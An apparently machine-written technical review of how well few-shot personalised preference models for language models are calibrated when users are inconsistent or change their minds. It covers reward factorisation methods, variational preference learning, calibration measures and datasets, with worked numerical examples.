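# Calibration of few-shot personalised preference models when users are inconsistent or change

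## What a personalised preference model is and what calibration means for it

A personalised preference model predicts which of two responses from a language model a particular person will prefer, on the strength of a few choices that the same person made earlier. Developers use the predictions to select among candidate answers, or as a training signal for the language model itself. A prediction usually takes the form of a probability, say 80% for the shorter of two answers. The model is calibrated if, among all the choices to which it gives 80%, about 80% turn out as predicted. (Research on recommender systems uses the word differently: a calibrated list there matches the mix of things a user liked before, the sense surveyed in *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025).)

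Accuracy does not guarantee calibration, because a model may pick the preferred response much more often than chance and still give its picks probabilities that are far too high. Calibration is difficult partly because the model often has only 5 to 15 comparisons from one user, according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). People also contradict themselves and change their minds, so even those few comparisons may be a poor guide to the user's next choice.

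### One reward model for everybody

Developers who tune language models on human feedback show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they pick. They then pool these comparisons and fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, converts the scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

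Here r(a) is the score of response a, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

This formula has no term for the person choosing. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A shared model fitted to both users gives the two answers nearly equal scores, which suit neither user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with numbers. If 51% of people prefer one response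 and 49% the other, a system that always serves the majority disappoints 49% of users every time, while a system that alternates between the two in those proportions disappoints everybody about half the time.

In their formal version, the shared model estimates the average, over all users, of each user's own probability. Suppose half the users pick response a nine times in ten and the other half pick it one time in ten. The shared model's estimate is then 50%, which is perfectly calibrated for this population. But anyone who has to choose a response without knowing the user will be right half the time, while someone who knows the user will be right 90% of the time. This gain comes entirely from disagreement between users. Barreto and colleagues show that where all users share one taste, a model that distinguishes between them has nothing to gain and may need more data to reach the same error.

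Personalisation is part of, or at least closely related to, pluralistic alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with differing values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that fitting the average preference treats variation between people as noise. They distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers faithfully from whichever perspective its user specifies. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

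Papers disagree on whether modelling a single person's preferences is part of pluralistic alignment. Sorensen and colleagues list customisation among the uses of steerable pluralism, and both Ryan and colleagues and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also put personalisation there. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat it as a neighbouring field, because predicting one person well is no evidence that a system represents the disagreement in a population, and matching a population is no evidence that it serves any one member. This difference between individual and population probably matters more than the classification, and it reappears as a purely statistical problem when one tries to check calibration.

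### Putting the user into the formula

A personal model cannot have a free score for every response, since a dozen choices would never pin the scores down. Barreto and colleagues instead learn a set of features from everybody's comparisons and leave only a short list of weights to be found for each new person. Write φ for the feature values of a response, Δφ for the difference in those values between a and b, and w for the user's weights. Then

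P(a preferred to b) = σ(w·Δφ / τ)

where w·Δφ adds up the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight. The number τ, the temperature, stands for the user's randomness. When τ is small the probability moves towards 0 or 1, and when it is large the probability moves towards 50%. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimate both w and τ from a person's choices. Doubling both would leave every probability unchanged, so they fix the scale by requiring the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. They also rescale the feature differences so that none exceeds 1 in size. With τ stuck at 1, such a model could never go above 73% or below 27%, however decided the user was.

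Many formulas leave out the temperature τ. The factorised reward that Lee and colleagues start from has separate weights for each user but no separate temperature, so a steady user and an erratic one with the same weights get the same predicted choice probabilities.

The weights may depend on time and context as well as on the user, which is enough to distinguish three things that look alike in a record of choices. Suppose a user weights brevity at 0.7 and detail at 0.3, and a short answer beats a long one by one point on brevity but loses by one point on detail. Then w·Δφ is 0.4, and with τ at 0.2 the user picks the short answer 88% of the time. The other 12% of the time, they pick the long one, although nothing about them has changed. This is called inconsistency, or response instability, and a study of choices about kidney allocation found it in real people.

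Now let the weights swap in June, so that detail counts for 0.7 and brevity for 0.3. The probability of the short answer drops to 12% and stays there. This is preference drift. Or let the user have the original weights for programming questions and the swapped ones for history, all year round. This is context-dependence, and the preference behind it is perfectly stable. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) reports a small study with people in which, for example, the sharpness of a utensil affected how far they wanted a robot to keep from a person. Six of the twelve participants shared one general pattern on this kind of distance, and the other six described five variations. ("Calibrated" in that title refers to features that adjust to context, which has nothing to do with probabilities.)

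Suppose that over a year the drifting user makes as many choices before June as after, and the context-dependent user makes as many about programming as about history. Both pick the short answer half the time, as does a user who weights brevity and detail equally and so has no preference. The correct probability that the next choice will be the short answer is 12% for the user who changed in June, 88% or 12% for the context-dependent user, depending on the topic, and 50% for the indifferent user. The pooled count alone is not enough to distinguish these users. Dates would help identify drift, and topics would help identify context dependence. Showing a user the same comparison again soon afterwards gives the most direct evidence about τ.

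### What five choices can tell

Suppose a user chooses between a concise answer and a long one five times, and picks the concise answer four times. The raw estimate of the user's rate of choosing concise answers is 4/5, or 0.80. This estimate is unreliable because a user whose true rate is 0.6 will also quite often pick the concise answer four times out of five.

Bayesian inference handles this by starting from a prior, a distribution over the possible rates before any data. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior after five choices is a Beta(5, 2) distribution. Its mean is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.71, and its central 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.96. The posterior gives an 11% chance that this user prefers the long answers more often than not.

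With only five answers, the choice of a uniform prior matters a good deal. If the prior instead centres on one half because other users' rates cluster there, with a weight equal to twenty earlier answers split evenly, the same five choices give 14/25, or 0.56. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes a system that builds such a prior from other people's completed sessions and updates it after every choice by a new user. The system uses this prior to select new pairs only while the prior predicts completed users' choices better than a learner that treats each user alone. That precaution seems sensible, because a prior built from people unlike the new user would give confident but wrong predictions.

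A second user has made 500 choices and picked the concise answer 355 times. The posterior mean is again 0.71, so the forecast for the next choice is 71% for both users, but the interval now runs from 0.67 to 0.75. A sixth answer would move the five-choice user's estimate to 0.75 or 0.63, whereas a 501st would hardly move the second user's. Much of the uncertainty about the five-choice user is epistemic, meaning that more answers would remove it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, traces this kind of uncertainty to limited feedback. The uncertainty about the second user is nearly all aleatoric, meaning randomness that would remain even if the weights and τ were known exactly. A single probability combines the two kinds, and the proportions cannot be recovered from it.

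More answers help only if they are informative about the user's current preferences. Ryan and colleagues point out that a choice doesn't reliably show why the user made it, since they may have liked the content or the presentation. If the more concise response in every pair was also the less formal one, no number of such pairs can separate a taste for brevity from a taste for informality. Shen and colleagues derive the general rule that comparisons give no direct information about combinations of weights along which the compared responses did not differ. More answers can also do harm when tastes drift, because five hundred choices made before and after a change of mind produce a narrow interval around an average that describes neither the old taste nor the new one.

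### The measures

Researchers test a personal model on target comparisons, which are choices by the same user that the model has not seen. Accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model assigns a probability above 50% to the response the user chose, so 51% counts the same as 99%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at the size of the numbers. One sorts the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and takes in each bin the gap between the average stated probability and the fraction of predictions that came true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

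ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |observed_m − stated_m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n the total. There is a trap here. Preference data usually come with the chosen response listed first, so "the first response wins" is true in every row, whatever the model predicts. *RewardUQ* avoids it by counting every comparison twice, once in each order with the opposite outcome, before the binning.

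The Brier score is the average of (p − z)², where p is the stated probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is now the probability that the model gave to the response the user actually chose. Lower is better for both. A model that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and an NLL of 0.693, which are useful baselines for reading published figures. On both measures, a model gets the best long-run score by stating the true probability. NLL penalises overconfident errors more heavily. Giving 99% to the wrong response scores 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on NLL, so a few such errors can dominate an average NLL.

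Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value. If a method produces 90% intervals for a user's weights, they should contain the true weights 90% of the time. Nobody can observe a real person's true weights, so researchers measure coverage on simulated users.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) shows, using ratings from 1,394 real people, that a model's probabilities can improve while its accuracy stays the same. It fits a slope and an offset for each person that convert the shared reward model's score into that person's rating, and pulls both towards the population average, more strongly where the person's own ratings leave them uncertain. A positive slope never changes which of two responses scores higher, so accuracy stayed at 68.3%, while NLL on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The improvement came from a minority of users, and the change for the median pair was close to zero. Fitting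 a separate line for each person cut the error in predicted ratings by 7.0% relative to one line for everyone, and adding the pull towards the average increased that reduction to 8.6%.

### Calibrated on the pool, wrong for each person

Suppose a model predicts a 0.7 probability that each of two users will choose the concise answer, and both users contribute the same number of comparisons. One user chooses the concise answer 90% of the time and the other 50%. Across both users, the concise answer wins 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated on the pooled data, but its prediction is off by 20 percentage points for each user. The table compares this model with one that predicts each user's true rate, using long-run averages for each measure.

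| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 0.7 for both users | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| States 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

Accuracy and pooled ECE do not reflect the difference. The Brier score and NLL do, so they are worth reporting alongside ECE. But neither measures only calibration. A Brier score of 0.21 may come from a model with the wrong probabilities or from users who are hard to predict, and we cannot tell which without the true rates.

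Wu and Bodhwani construct a more drastic case, in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a hypothetical model swaps these probabilities. The overall share is 50% in both the model and the population, but the model's prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. ECE would catch this reversal, because events predicted at 20% would happen 80% of the time. It misses the errors for the user at 0.9 and the user at 0.5 because their predictions fall into the same bin.

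Five choices per user are too few to measure calibration for each user separately. Suppose the model gives 70% on five comparisons and the true rate is also 70%. The observed frequency can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so it can never equal 70%, and the gap averages 17 percentage points even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The result also does not reliably distinguish between users. Four hits out of five have a probability of 36% if the true rate is 0.7, 33% if it is 0.9, and 16% if it is 0.5. Estimating one person's rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 80 target comparisons with the same stated probability, and more if the predictions are spread over several bins.

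Researchers can still fit a calibration curve for a single user, as *PerSPL* (2026) does. Its curve rises in steps and maps a reward score to the probability that a response with that score was chosen in a comparison. Five comparisons would supply ten scores for such a curve. However, *PerSPL* uses the curve to find further responses that it can label with confidence for training, so the curve is part of the model and does not test it. Researchers can also test calibration on groups, such as all users with fewer than ten reference comparisons (the comparisons from which the model infers a user's preferences). This is worth doing, but opposite errors cancel within a group as they do in the pool.

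### Three datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 real people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Lee and colleagues report an average of 5.7 conversations per user. Participants rated responses on a slider from 1 to 100 without seeing the number, and later researchers derived comparisons from these ratings. Lee and colleagues compare the highest-rated and lowest-rated responses at each turn, while Ryan and colleagues use all pairs except those less than ten points apart. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise within one person's ratings. They also asked participants for a mixture of ordinary, value-laden and controversial conversations, so a person's preferences may vary with context. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so the ratings are unlikely to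 capture drift.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated users. It contains eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts, all scored by ten existing reward models. Each simulated user is a random set of ten weights, one per reward model, and prefers the response with the higher weighted score. Such a user has consistent preferences that never change and the same weights for every topic, so τ is zero in the formula above. More answers would therefore remove all the uncertainty about its preferences, and good calibration on PersonalLLM is no evidence of good calibration on inconsistent people. Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim to depict human behaviour with high fidelity.

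Reddit TL;DR, a dataset from 2020, contains human annotators' comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Lee and colleagues keep annotators with at least 50 comparisons and draw 40 of them at random. Their figures for unseen users, whose comparisons were not used to train the shared model, show how differently the three datasets are built.

| Dataset | Who chooses | Unseen users | Reference comparisons per user | Target comparisons per user |
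|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real participants | 623 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated users | 1,000 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| TL;DR | Human annotators | 20 | 50.0 | 1,146.4 |

Only TL;DR has enough target comparisons to check calibration for each person, but Lee and colleagues report calibration on it for the annotators as a group. It is also the least personal of the three, since an annotator's judgement of which summary is better is rather different from a user's choice of the answer that suits them.

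## Reward factorisation: fitting a few weights per user

Most methods that work from a handful of comparisons keep the formula σ(w·Δφ), with shared features φ and a few weights w for each user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, PReF, which explicitly measures how uncertain the user's weights are. PReF uses this measure to choose what to ask next, but not to moderate its predictions.

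PReF calls the features base reward functions, since each scores responses as a small reward model would. The weights may be negative, so a single function that runs from long-winded to concise can serve users who prefer either. PReF has no temperature τ, so the size of the weights also has to reflect how consistently the user answers. Doubling every weight describes someone with the same tastes who answers less randomly.

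### Learning the base functions from many users

The preference data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where a 1 or 0 in each cell shows which response the user picked. If the cells held the true probabilities of these choices, applying the inverse of the logistic function would turn them into score differences, and the table would factor into users' weights times feature differences. In practice, each filled cell holds only a single answer, and most cells are empty.

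Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a singular value decomposition of this table, which finds the few patterns of agreement between users that account for most of the entries. This gives rough starting values for each user's weights and each pair's feature differences. They train a small language model to reproduce these features from the text, then adjust the model and the weights together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. When they started from random values instead, the results varied much more between training runs.

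The factorisation has no natural scale, because multiplying every base function by ten and dividing every weight by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues fix the scale by penalising large weights.

The decomposition also needs several users to have judged the same pair. PRISM's participants each held their own conversations, so their judgements do not overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the participants from their profiles, with 50 simulated users for each pair. This produced about 110,000 comparisons, which still fill only 3% of the user-by-pair table. Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as concise and informal. GPT-4o makes these users' choices too, so all of PReF's base functions are learned from simulated choices.

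The number of users seems to matter more than the number of answers from each, whoever supplies the choices. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training error and true error. The bound shrinks to zero as the number of users grows, but it levels off above zero if only the number of answers per user grows.

### Estimating the weights and choosing the next question

For a new user the base functions stay fixed. Write Δφ_s for the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one in comparison s. PReF picks the weights that maximise

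Σ ln σ(w·Δφ_s) − (β/2)‖w‖²

The first term is the log-likelihood of the user's answers. The second is the penalty, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and β sets its strength. The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would reward large weights, but the rest of its derivation requires a minus sign. With the features fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution.

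To find out what the answers have left open, Shenfeld and colleagues build a confidence set, a region of weights around the estimate that contains the user's true weights with a chosen probability. Its shape comes from a matrix that accumulates information as the answers arrive:

H = Σ p_s(1 − p_s) Δφ_s Δφ_sᵀ + βI

Here p_s is the fitted probability of the answer to comparison s, and I is the identity matrix. Each comparison adds information along the direction in which its two responses differed, and adds most when p_s is near one half. The uncertainty of a candidate pair is the largest error in its score difference that the confidence set allows, which equals a constant times √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ). PReF has the user compare the pair with the largest uncertainty. It can also use a language model to write such a pair, by steering one response towards the most uncertain direction and the other away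 from it.

Here, "most uncertain" refers only to epistemic uncertainty, in the previous section's terms, and not to aleatoric uncertainty. A pair can therefore have a prediction of 50% and still get a low score from PReF. This happens when the weights are well known and the user is indifferent between the two responses, because the user's answer would add little information about the weights.

The confidence set that PReF can compute is too wide to show how accurately the model has estimated a user's preferences. Its radius includes a factor of e^d, where d is the number of base functions. With the eight functions used on Attributes, that factor is nearly 3,000, so the set rules out almost nothing about the user. As Shenfeld and colleagues point out, this doesn't affect the choice of questions, because the radius is the same for every pair and so doesn't change their ranking. The set's guarantee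 also assumes that the user has one fixed set of true weights and answers according to the formula, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences drift. Shenfeld and colleagues give no coverage figures for the set.

### Results with 5 to 20 answers

On Attributes, PReF scored 77% after 5 answers from a new user, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Variational preference learning (VPL), the subject of the next section, scored 78%, 80% and 80%, and PAL, described below, scored 56%, 59% and 61%. It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure, because the text describes them as AUC-ROC and the table's caption describes them as win rates over the unpersonalised model's responses. AUC-ROC is the chance that a pair whose first response the user prefers gets a higher predicted probability than a pair whose first response the user rejects, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. The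 percentages don't measure calibration under either description, because multiplying every weight by ten would change neither the AUC-ROC nor which of several responses scores highest.

With selected questions, PReF needed only 15 to reach the performance that took over 40 questions picked at random. On the simulated PRISM users, its responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10, with a language model as the judge. Responses prompted with the instructions that PRISM participants had written for themselves did so 61.9% of the time.

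Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Their appendix breaks down the results for 25. Each volunteer first made 15 comparisons that PReF selected, then 15 between an ordinary GPT-4o answer and one chosen to suit the fitted weights. The personalised answer won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers almost always preferred it, and others were close to indifferent.

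This is decent evidence that 15 answers from a real person carry usable information, even when the base functions were learned from simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues report only the win rate, so it is unclear whether the fitted probabilities were right. The study's 400 or so evaluation choices were enough for at least a rough calibration check on the group. The "calibration set" they mention is the set of comparisons used to fit new users' weights. They also never repeated a prompt, so the study has no direct measure of how often the volunteers would have contradicted themselves.

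### Three answers that agree

Suppose the only base function is concision, and a user answers three comparisons in which the two responses differ by one point on it. The user picks the more concise response every time. Without a penalty on the user's weight w, the likelihood of these answers is σ(w)³, which is 0.39 at w = 1, 0.86 at w = 3 and 0.98 at w = 5. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as w grows, so the maximum-likelihood weight is infinite. With that weight, the model predicts with 100% certainty that the user will always choose the more concise response, however small the difference.

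A penalty makes the weight finite. Setting the derivative of the penalised likelihood to zero gives 3(1 − σ(w)) = βw, which has one solution for each β:

| Penalty β | Fitted weight | Stated probability of a fourth concise choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 2.43 | 92% |
| 0.02 | 3.68 | 98% |
| 0 | infinite | 100% |

The three answers are the same in every row, so the difference between 71% and 98% comes entirely from the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues list a regularisation weight of 0.02 among their settings. The scale of the base functions also matters, since halving every feature difference has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty.

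The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior on each weight with mean zero and variance 1/β. At β = 0.02 the standard deviation is about 7. This prior assumes that, given a one-point difference, about two thirds of users would each choose the same way at least 95% of the time. That may be true of simulated users with fixed traits, but it seems a strong assumption about people. Using a full posterior over the weights (see the section on Bayesian pairwise merging) would not by itself remove the problem, because averaging over all the weights that this prior and the three answers allow only lowers the prediction from 98% to 96%. It is better to choose β by the negative log-likelihood on held-out comparisons from other users, so that the model's confidence depends on how consistent those users were.

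If the same user picks the long response in a fourth comparison, the unpenalised weight falls from infinity to ln 3, or about 1.1, and the predicted probability falls from 100% to 75%. At β = 0.02, the probability falls from 98% to 74%. One inconsistent choice therefore changes the forecast a lot, whether it reflects inattention or a real exception.

With several base functions, the weights grow without bound whenever some weighting reproduces every answer, which can happen even if the answers contradict each other in the ordinary sense. With eight adjustable weights, this happens easily. For a user who decides by tossing a coin, some weighting reproduces any set of up to eight answers perfectly, provided the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways, as PReF's selected pairs are meant to. By a standard counting formula, the chance of a perfect fit is still 98% for ten coin tosses, 60% for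 fifteen and 18% for twenty.

The penalty only partly limits the damage. Suppose eight questions each isolate one base function, with a one-point difference, and a user who answers by coin toss answers each question once. At β = 0.02, the model gives a 94% probability that the user would repeat each answer, when the true probability is 50%. This is probably the approach's most serious weakness for inconsistent users. Spreading the questions over as many directions as possible is an efficient way to learn a steady user's tastes, but it leaves no direction with a second answer that could reveal inconsistency.

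### Weights that sum to one: LoRe and PAL

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which keeps them finite without a penalty. All users share a linear map from a response's embedding (the list of numbers a pretrained reward model uses to represent it) to between 2 and 50 base rewards. For a new user, *LoRe* keeps the map fixed and fits only the weights, again by maximum likelihood.

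Under this constraint, the scale of the shared base rewards caps the model's confidence, and the number of answers has no effect once the weight reaches the end of its range. Suppose there are two base rewards, one for concision and one for detail, and in each comparison the concise response leads by one point on the first and trails by one point on the second. With weight v on concision, its total lead is v − (1 − v), or 2v − 1. If the user picks the concise response once, the best fit is v = 1, and the predicted probability is σ(1), or 73%. If the user picks it three hundred times in a row, the fit and the probability are the same. If the base rewards were five times larger, the probability would be 99% in both cases.

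The cap is learned from the training users and presumably reflects how steady they were on average, which is a sensible default. However, a new user who is unusually steady or erratic cannot have their own scale, whereas PReF can represent an erratic user with small weights.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same constraint but models taste differently. In one version, each user has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. All users share the mapping into this space and a small number K of prototype points. A new user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes, so only K weights have to be fitted. A second version replaces the points with prototype functions of the prompt, so that the ideal can depend on the question. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot represent a user whose taste lies outside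 the region spanned by the prototypes. Such a user gets the nearest available mixture, and the output does not show that the fit is poor.

PAL comes with a theorem on how many answers a new user must give. Let D be the length of the embedding, N the number of training users and m the number of comparisons from the new user. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss exceeds the best achievable by at most about

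√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

The second term arises because the user is known only from m answers, and it halves when m quadruples. It depends on K, the number of prototypes, and not on D, so the number of answers needed grows with K, which can be as low as two. In earlier theory without prototypes, the number of answers needed per user grew with D.

The proof assumes that the mapping is linear and that the compared items are drawn at random from a sphere. The first term is small only when N is well above D², which means more than a million training users for an embedding of 1,000 numbers. Bounds of this kind are often pessimistic, so the result is more useful for explaining why prototypes help than for deciding how many questions to ask. It applies to loss averaged over users and does not guarantee anything about the probabilities for any one person. Chen and colleagues leave open which function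 converts a difference in scores into a probability, and they allow it to differ between users without estimating it for each.

In its main few-shot test, PAL predicted 91.6% of unseen users' choices correctly from 10 comparisons each, close to the 92.8% for users seen in training. An earlier personalised method reached 55% on unseen users. But the test uses a version of Reddit TL;DR in which a majority of users always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. In principle, a single comparison is enough to tell which group a user belongs to, and no user ever contradicts an earlier answer.

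### A learned starting point: Meta Reward Modeling

In the fits so far, a penalty or constraint limits how far the user's answers move the weights, but the starting weights are not learned. Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns a set of starting weights and shares them, along with two base reward functions, among all users. It fits a new user's weights by taking one step of gradient descent from the starting weights on that user's comparisons.

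The training imitates this situation. For each training user, Cai and colleagues take the step using 10% of the user's comparisons, measure the loss on the other 90%, and then adjust the starting weights and the base functions to reduce that loss. This is attractive for calibration because the loss is the negative log-likelihood of choices that the user's weights were not fitted to, so training penalises overconfidence after a few answers. Maximum likelihood on the user's own answers lacks this penalty.

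A single step also keeps the weights finite, and its size replaces the penalty in limiting how far they move. In the example with three concise choices, a plain gradient step from a weight of zero gives 54% with a learning rate of 0.1 and 82% with a learning rate of 1. The starting weights act like the centre of a prior, so a user with hardly any answers gets predictions close to those for a typical user, whereas PReF's penalty would pull the predictions towards 50%.

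Cai and colleagues give extra weight in training to users with high losses, whom they describe as having unique or inconsistent feedback. Better base functions may help with users who have unusual tastes, but no per-user weights will predict the choices of someone who answers at random. Training more heavily on random answers should push everybody's probabilities towards 50%. Cai and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unknown whether this happens in practice.

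The extra weighting is meant to help the worst-served users, and on PRISM the tenth of unseen users with the lowest accuracy averaged 37.9% with it and 37.2% without. Both figures may reflect bad luck more than anything about those users. Suppose the model had a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user had nine target comparisons, about as many as in the PRISM split described earlier. The worst tenth would average about 37% through bad luck alone.

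The four methods differ in what stops a few answers from producing certainty:

| Method | Shared by all users | Fitted for each user | What limits the weights | Uncertainty about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 6 or 8 base functions | One weight per function, of either sign | A penalty | Computed to choose questions; coverage not reported |
| LoRe | 2 to 50 base functions | Non-negative weights that sum to one | The constraint | None |
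| PAL | A mapping and K prototypes | Non-negative weights that sum to one | The constraint | None; a theorem bounds the average loss |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 2 base functions and starting weights | Two weights | Stopping after one step | None |

Even the accuracy figures are less settled than the papers suggest. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicts 71.0% of unseen PRISM users' choices correctly from fewer than four comparisons each, against 61.0% for a single shared Bradley–Terry model. When Cai and colleagues ran both on PRISM, also excluding users with fewer than six conversations, LoRe got 63.1% and the shared model 64.2%. It is unclear why the results differ. In the same tests, PAL got 61.4% and Meta Reward Modeling got 64.9%, only 0.7 points above the shared model. (Meta Reward Modeling's headline figure of 65.2% uses embeddings from a newer reward model.) Lee and colleagues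 have since run their own comparison against an unpersonalised baseline, discussed below with their method of replacing the single score difference with a distribution.

If four comparisons from a real person improve accuracy by less than a percentage point, the correct personalised probabilities are probably close to the shared model's in most cases. A method whose predictions move far from the shared model's after four comparisons is then likely to be overconfident, however it keeps its weights finite.

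## Variational preference learning: when the model ignores the user's answers

The methods in the previous section fit a new user's weights by optimisation. Variational preference learning (VPL) instead trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn the user's reference comparisons directly into a probability distribution over that user's tastes. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* and proposed using the distribution to measure uncertainty about the user. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions by this measure gave the same performance with half as many questions. They also suggested that a model could decline to answer when its uncertainty stays high. Both uses assume that the distribution depends on the user's answers, and later experiments found cases where it does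 not.

### The encoder and its training objective

The encoder describes each user by a hidden variable z, a list of 512 or 1,024 numbers in the language experiments. A pretrained language model first converts each response, together with its prompt, into an embedding. The encoder combines the embeddings from all the user's comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for every number in z. These define a Gaussian, written q(z | D), where D stands for the user's comparisons. VPL draws a z from this Gaussian and passes it to the reward model along with each new response:

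P(a preferred to b | z) = σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z))

The encoder and the reward model learn together, by maximising the average over users of

E[ln P(user's choice | z)] − β·KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the log-likelihood of the user's choices, averaged over draws of z. Maximising it trains the encoder to put into z whatever helps predict those choices. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a prior p(z), typically a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the encoder's distribution shifts or narrows. Training therefore favours a narrow distribution only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the increase in the KL term.

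The weight β determines whether the width of the distribution is a meaningful measure of uncertainty. At β = 1, the best possible q for a given reward model is the Bayesian posterior. At a smaller β, the best q is the posterior we would get if the user had given every answer 1/β times. The user who picked the concise response four times out of five had a 95% interval from 0.36 to 0.96 under a uniform prior. With β at 0.1, the five choices count as fifty, and the interval shrinks to between 0.67 and 0.89.

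Poddar and colleagues list a β of 0.0001 for one of their language datasets and 0 for the other. At 0, nothing in the objective keeps the distribution wide, because a single best z predicts the recorded choices at least as well as any spread of values. Any width that remains after training therefore can't be interpreted as posterior uncertainty.

### Simulated users, with and without reversed answers

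All the users in these experiments are simulated. The Pets dataset has two types of user, who both like birds most and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. In UltraFeedback-P, each user prefers whichever response scores higher on one of four attributes, using GPT-4's scores from an existing dataset. The two-user version, UF-P-2, has one user for helpfulness and one for honesty, and keeps only the pairs on which they disagree. The four-user version, UF-P-4, adds users for instruction-following and truthfulness, and drops the pairs on which all four agree.

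With GPT-2 as the language model and at most eight reference comparisons, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly on UF-P-2 and 61.5% on UF-P-4. A shared Bradley–Terry model got 49.8% and 53.5%.

Poddar and colleagues say they are less concerned with inconsistent people than with people who consistently differ from one another. But they also reversed some of the reference answers at test time, which imitates response instability. VPL still beat the shared model when a quarter of the answers were reversed, but only matched it when half were.

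The dataset's design explains much of this robustness. If there are only two possible users and they disagree on every question, the majority of eight answers still points to the right user about 93% of the time when each answer has a one-in-four chance of being reversed. But the appropriate confidence depends heavily on how the answers split. A six-to-two split implies a 99% probability for the likelier user, five to three implies 90%, and four to four leaves it at 50%. The training users never contradicted themselves, so VPL could not have learned these probabilities from training. The only reported result of the noise test is accuracy, which doesn't show whether VPL became less confident as the answers became less consistent.

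### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL's encoder often stops distinguishing between users. It returns a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 in every dimension, whatever the user answered, and the reward model makes its predictions without using z. This is posterior collapse, a known problem in variational autoencoders, the family of models from which VPL takes its design. Kim and Kim believe they are the first to report it in preference learning. (*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the same name for a different failure, in which VPL's encoder produced invalid numbers in two simulated control tasks.)

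Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the model ignores the user's answers. Noisy answers and long, varied texts make it hard for the encoder to learn anything stable, so the reward model learns to ignore the encoder's output. The reward model also receives the whole prompt and response, which may be enough to predict many choices without information about the user.

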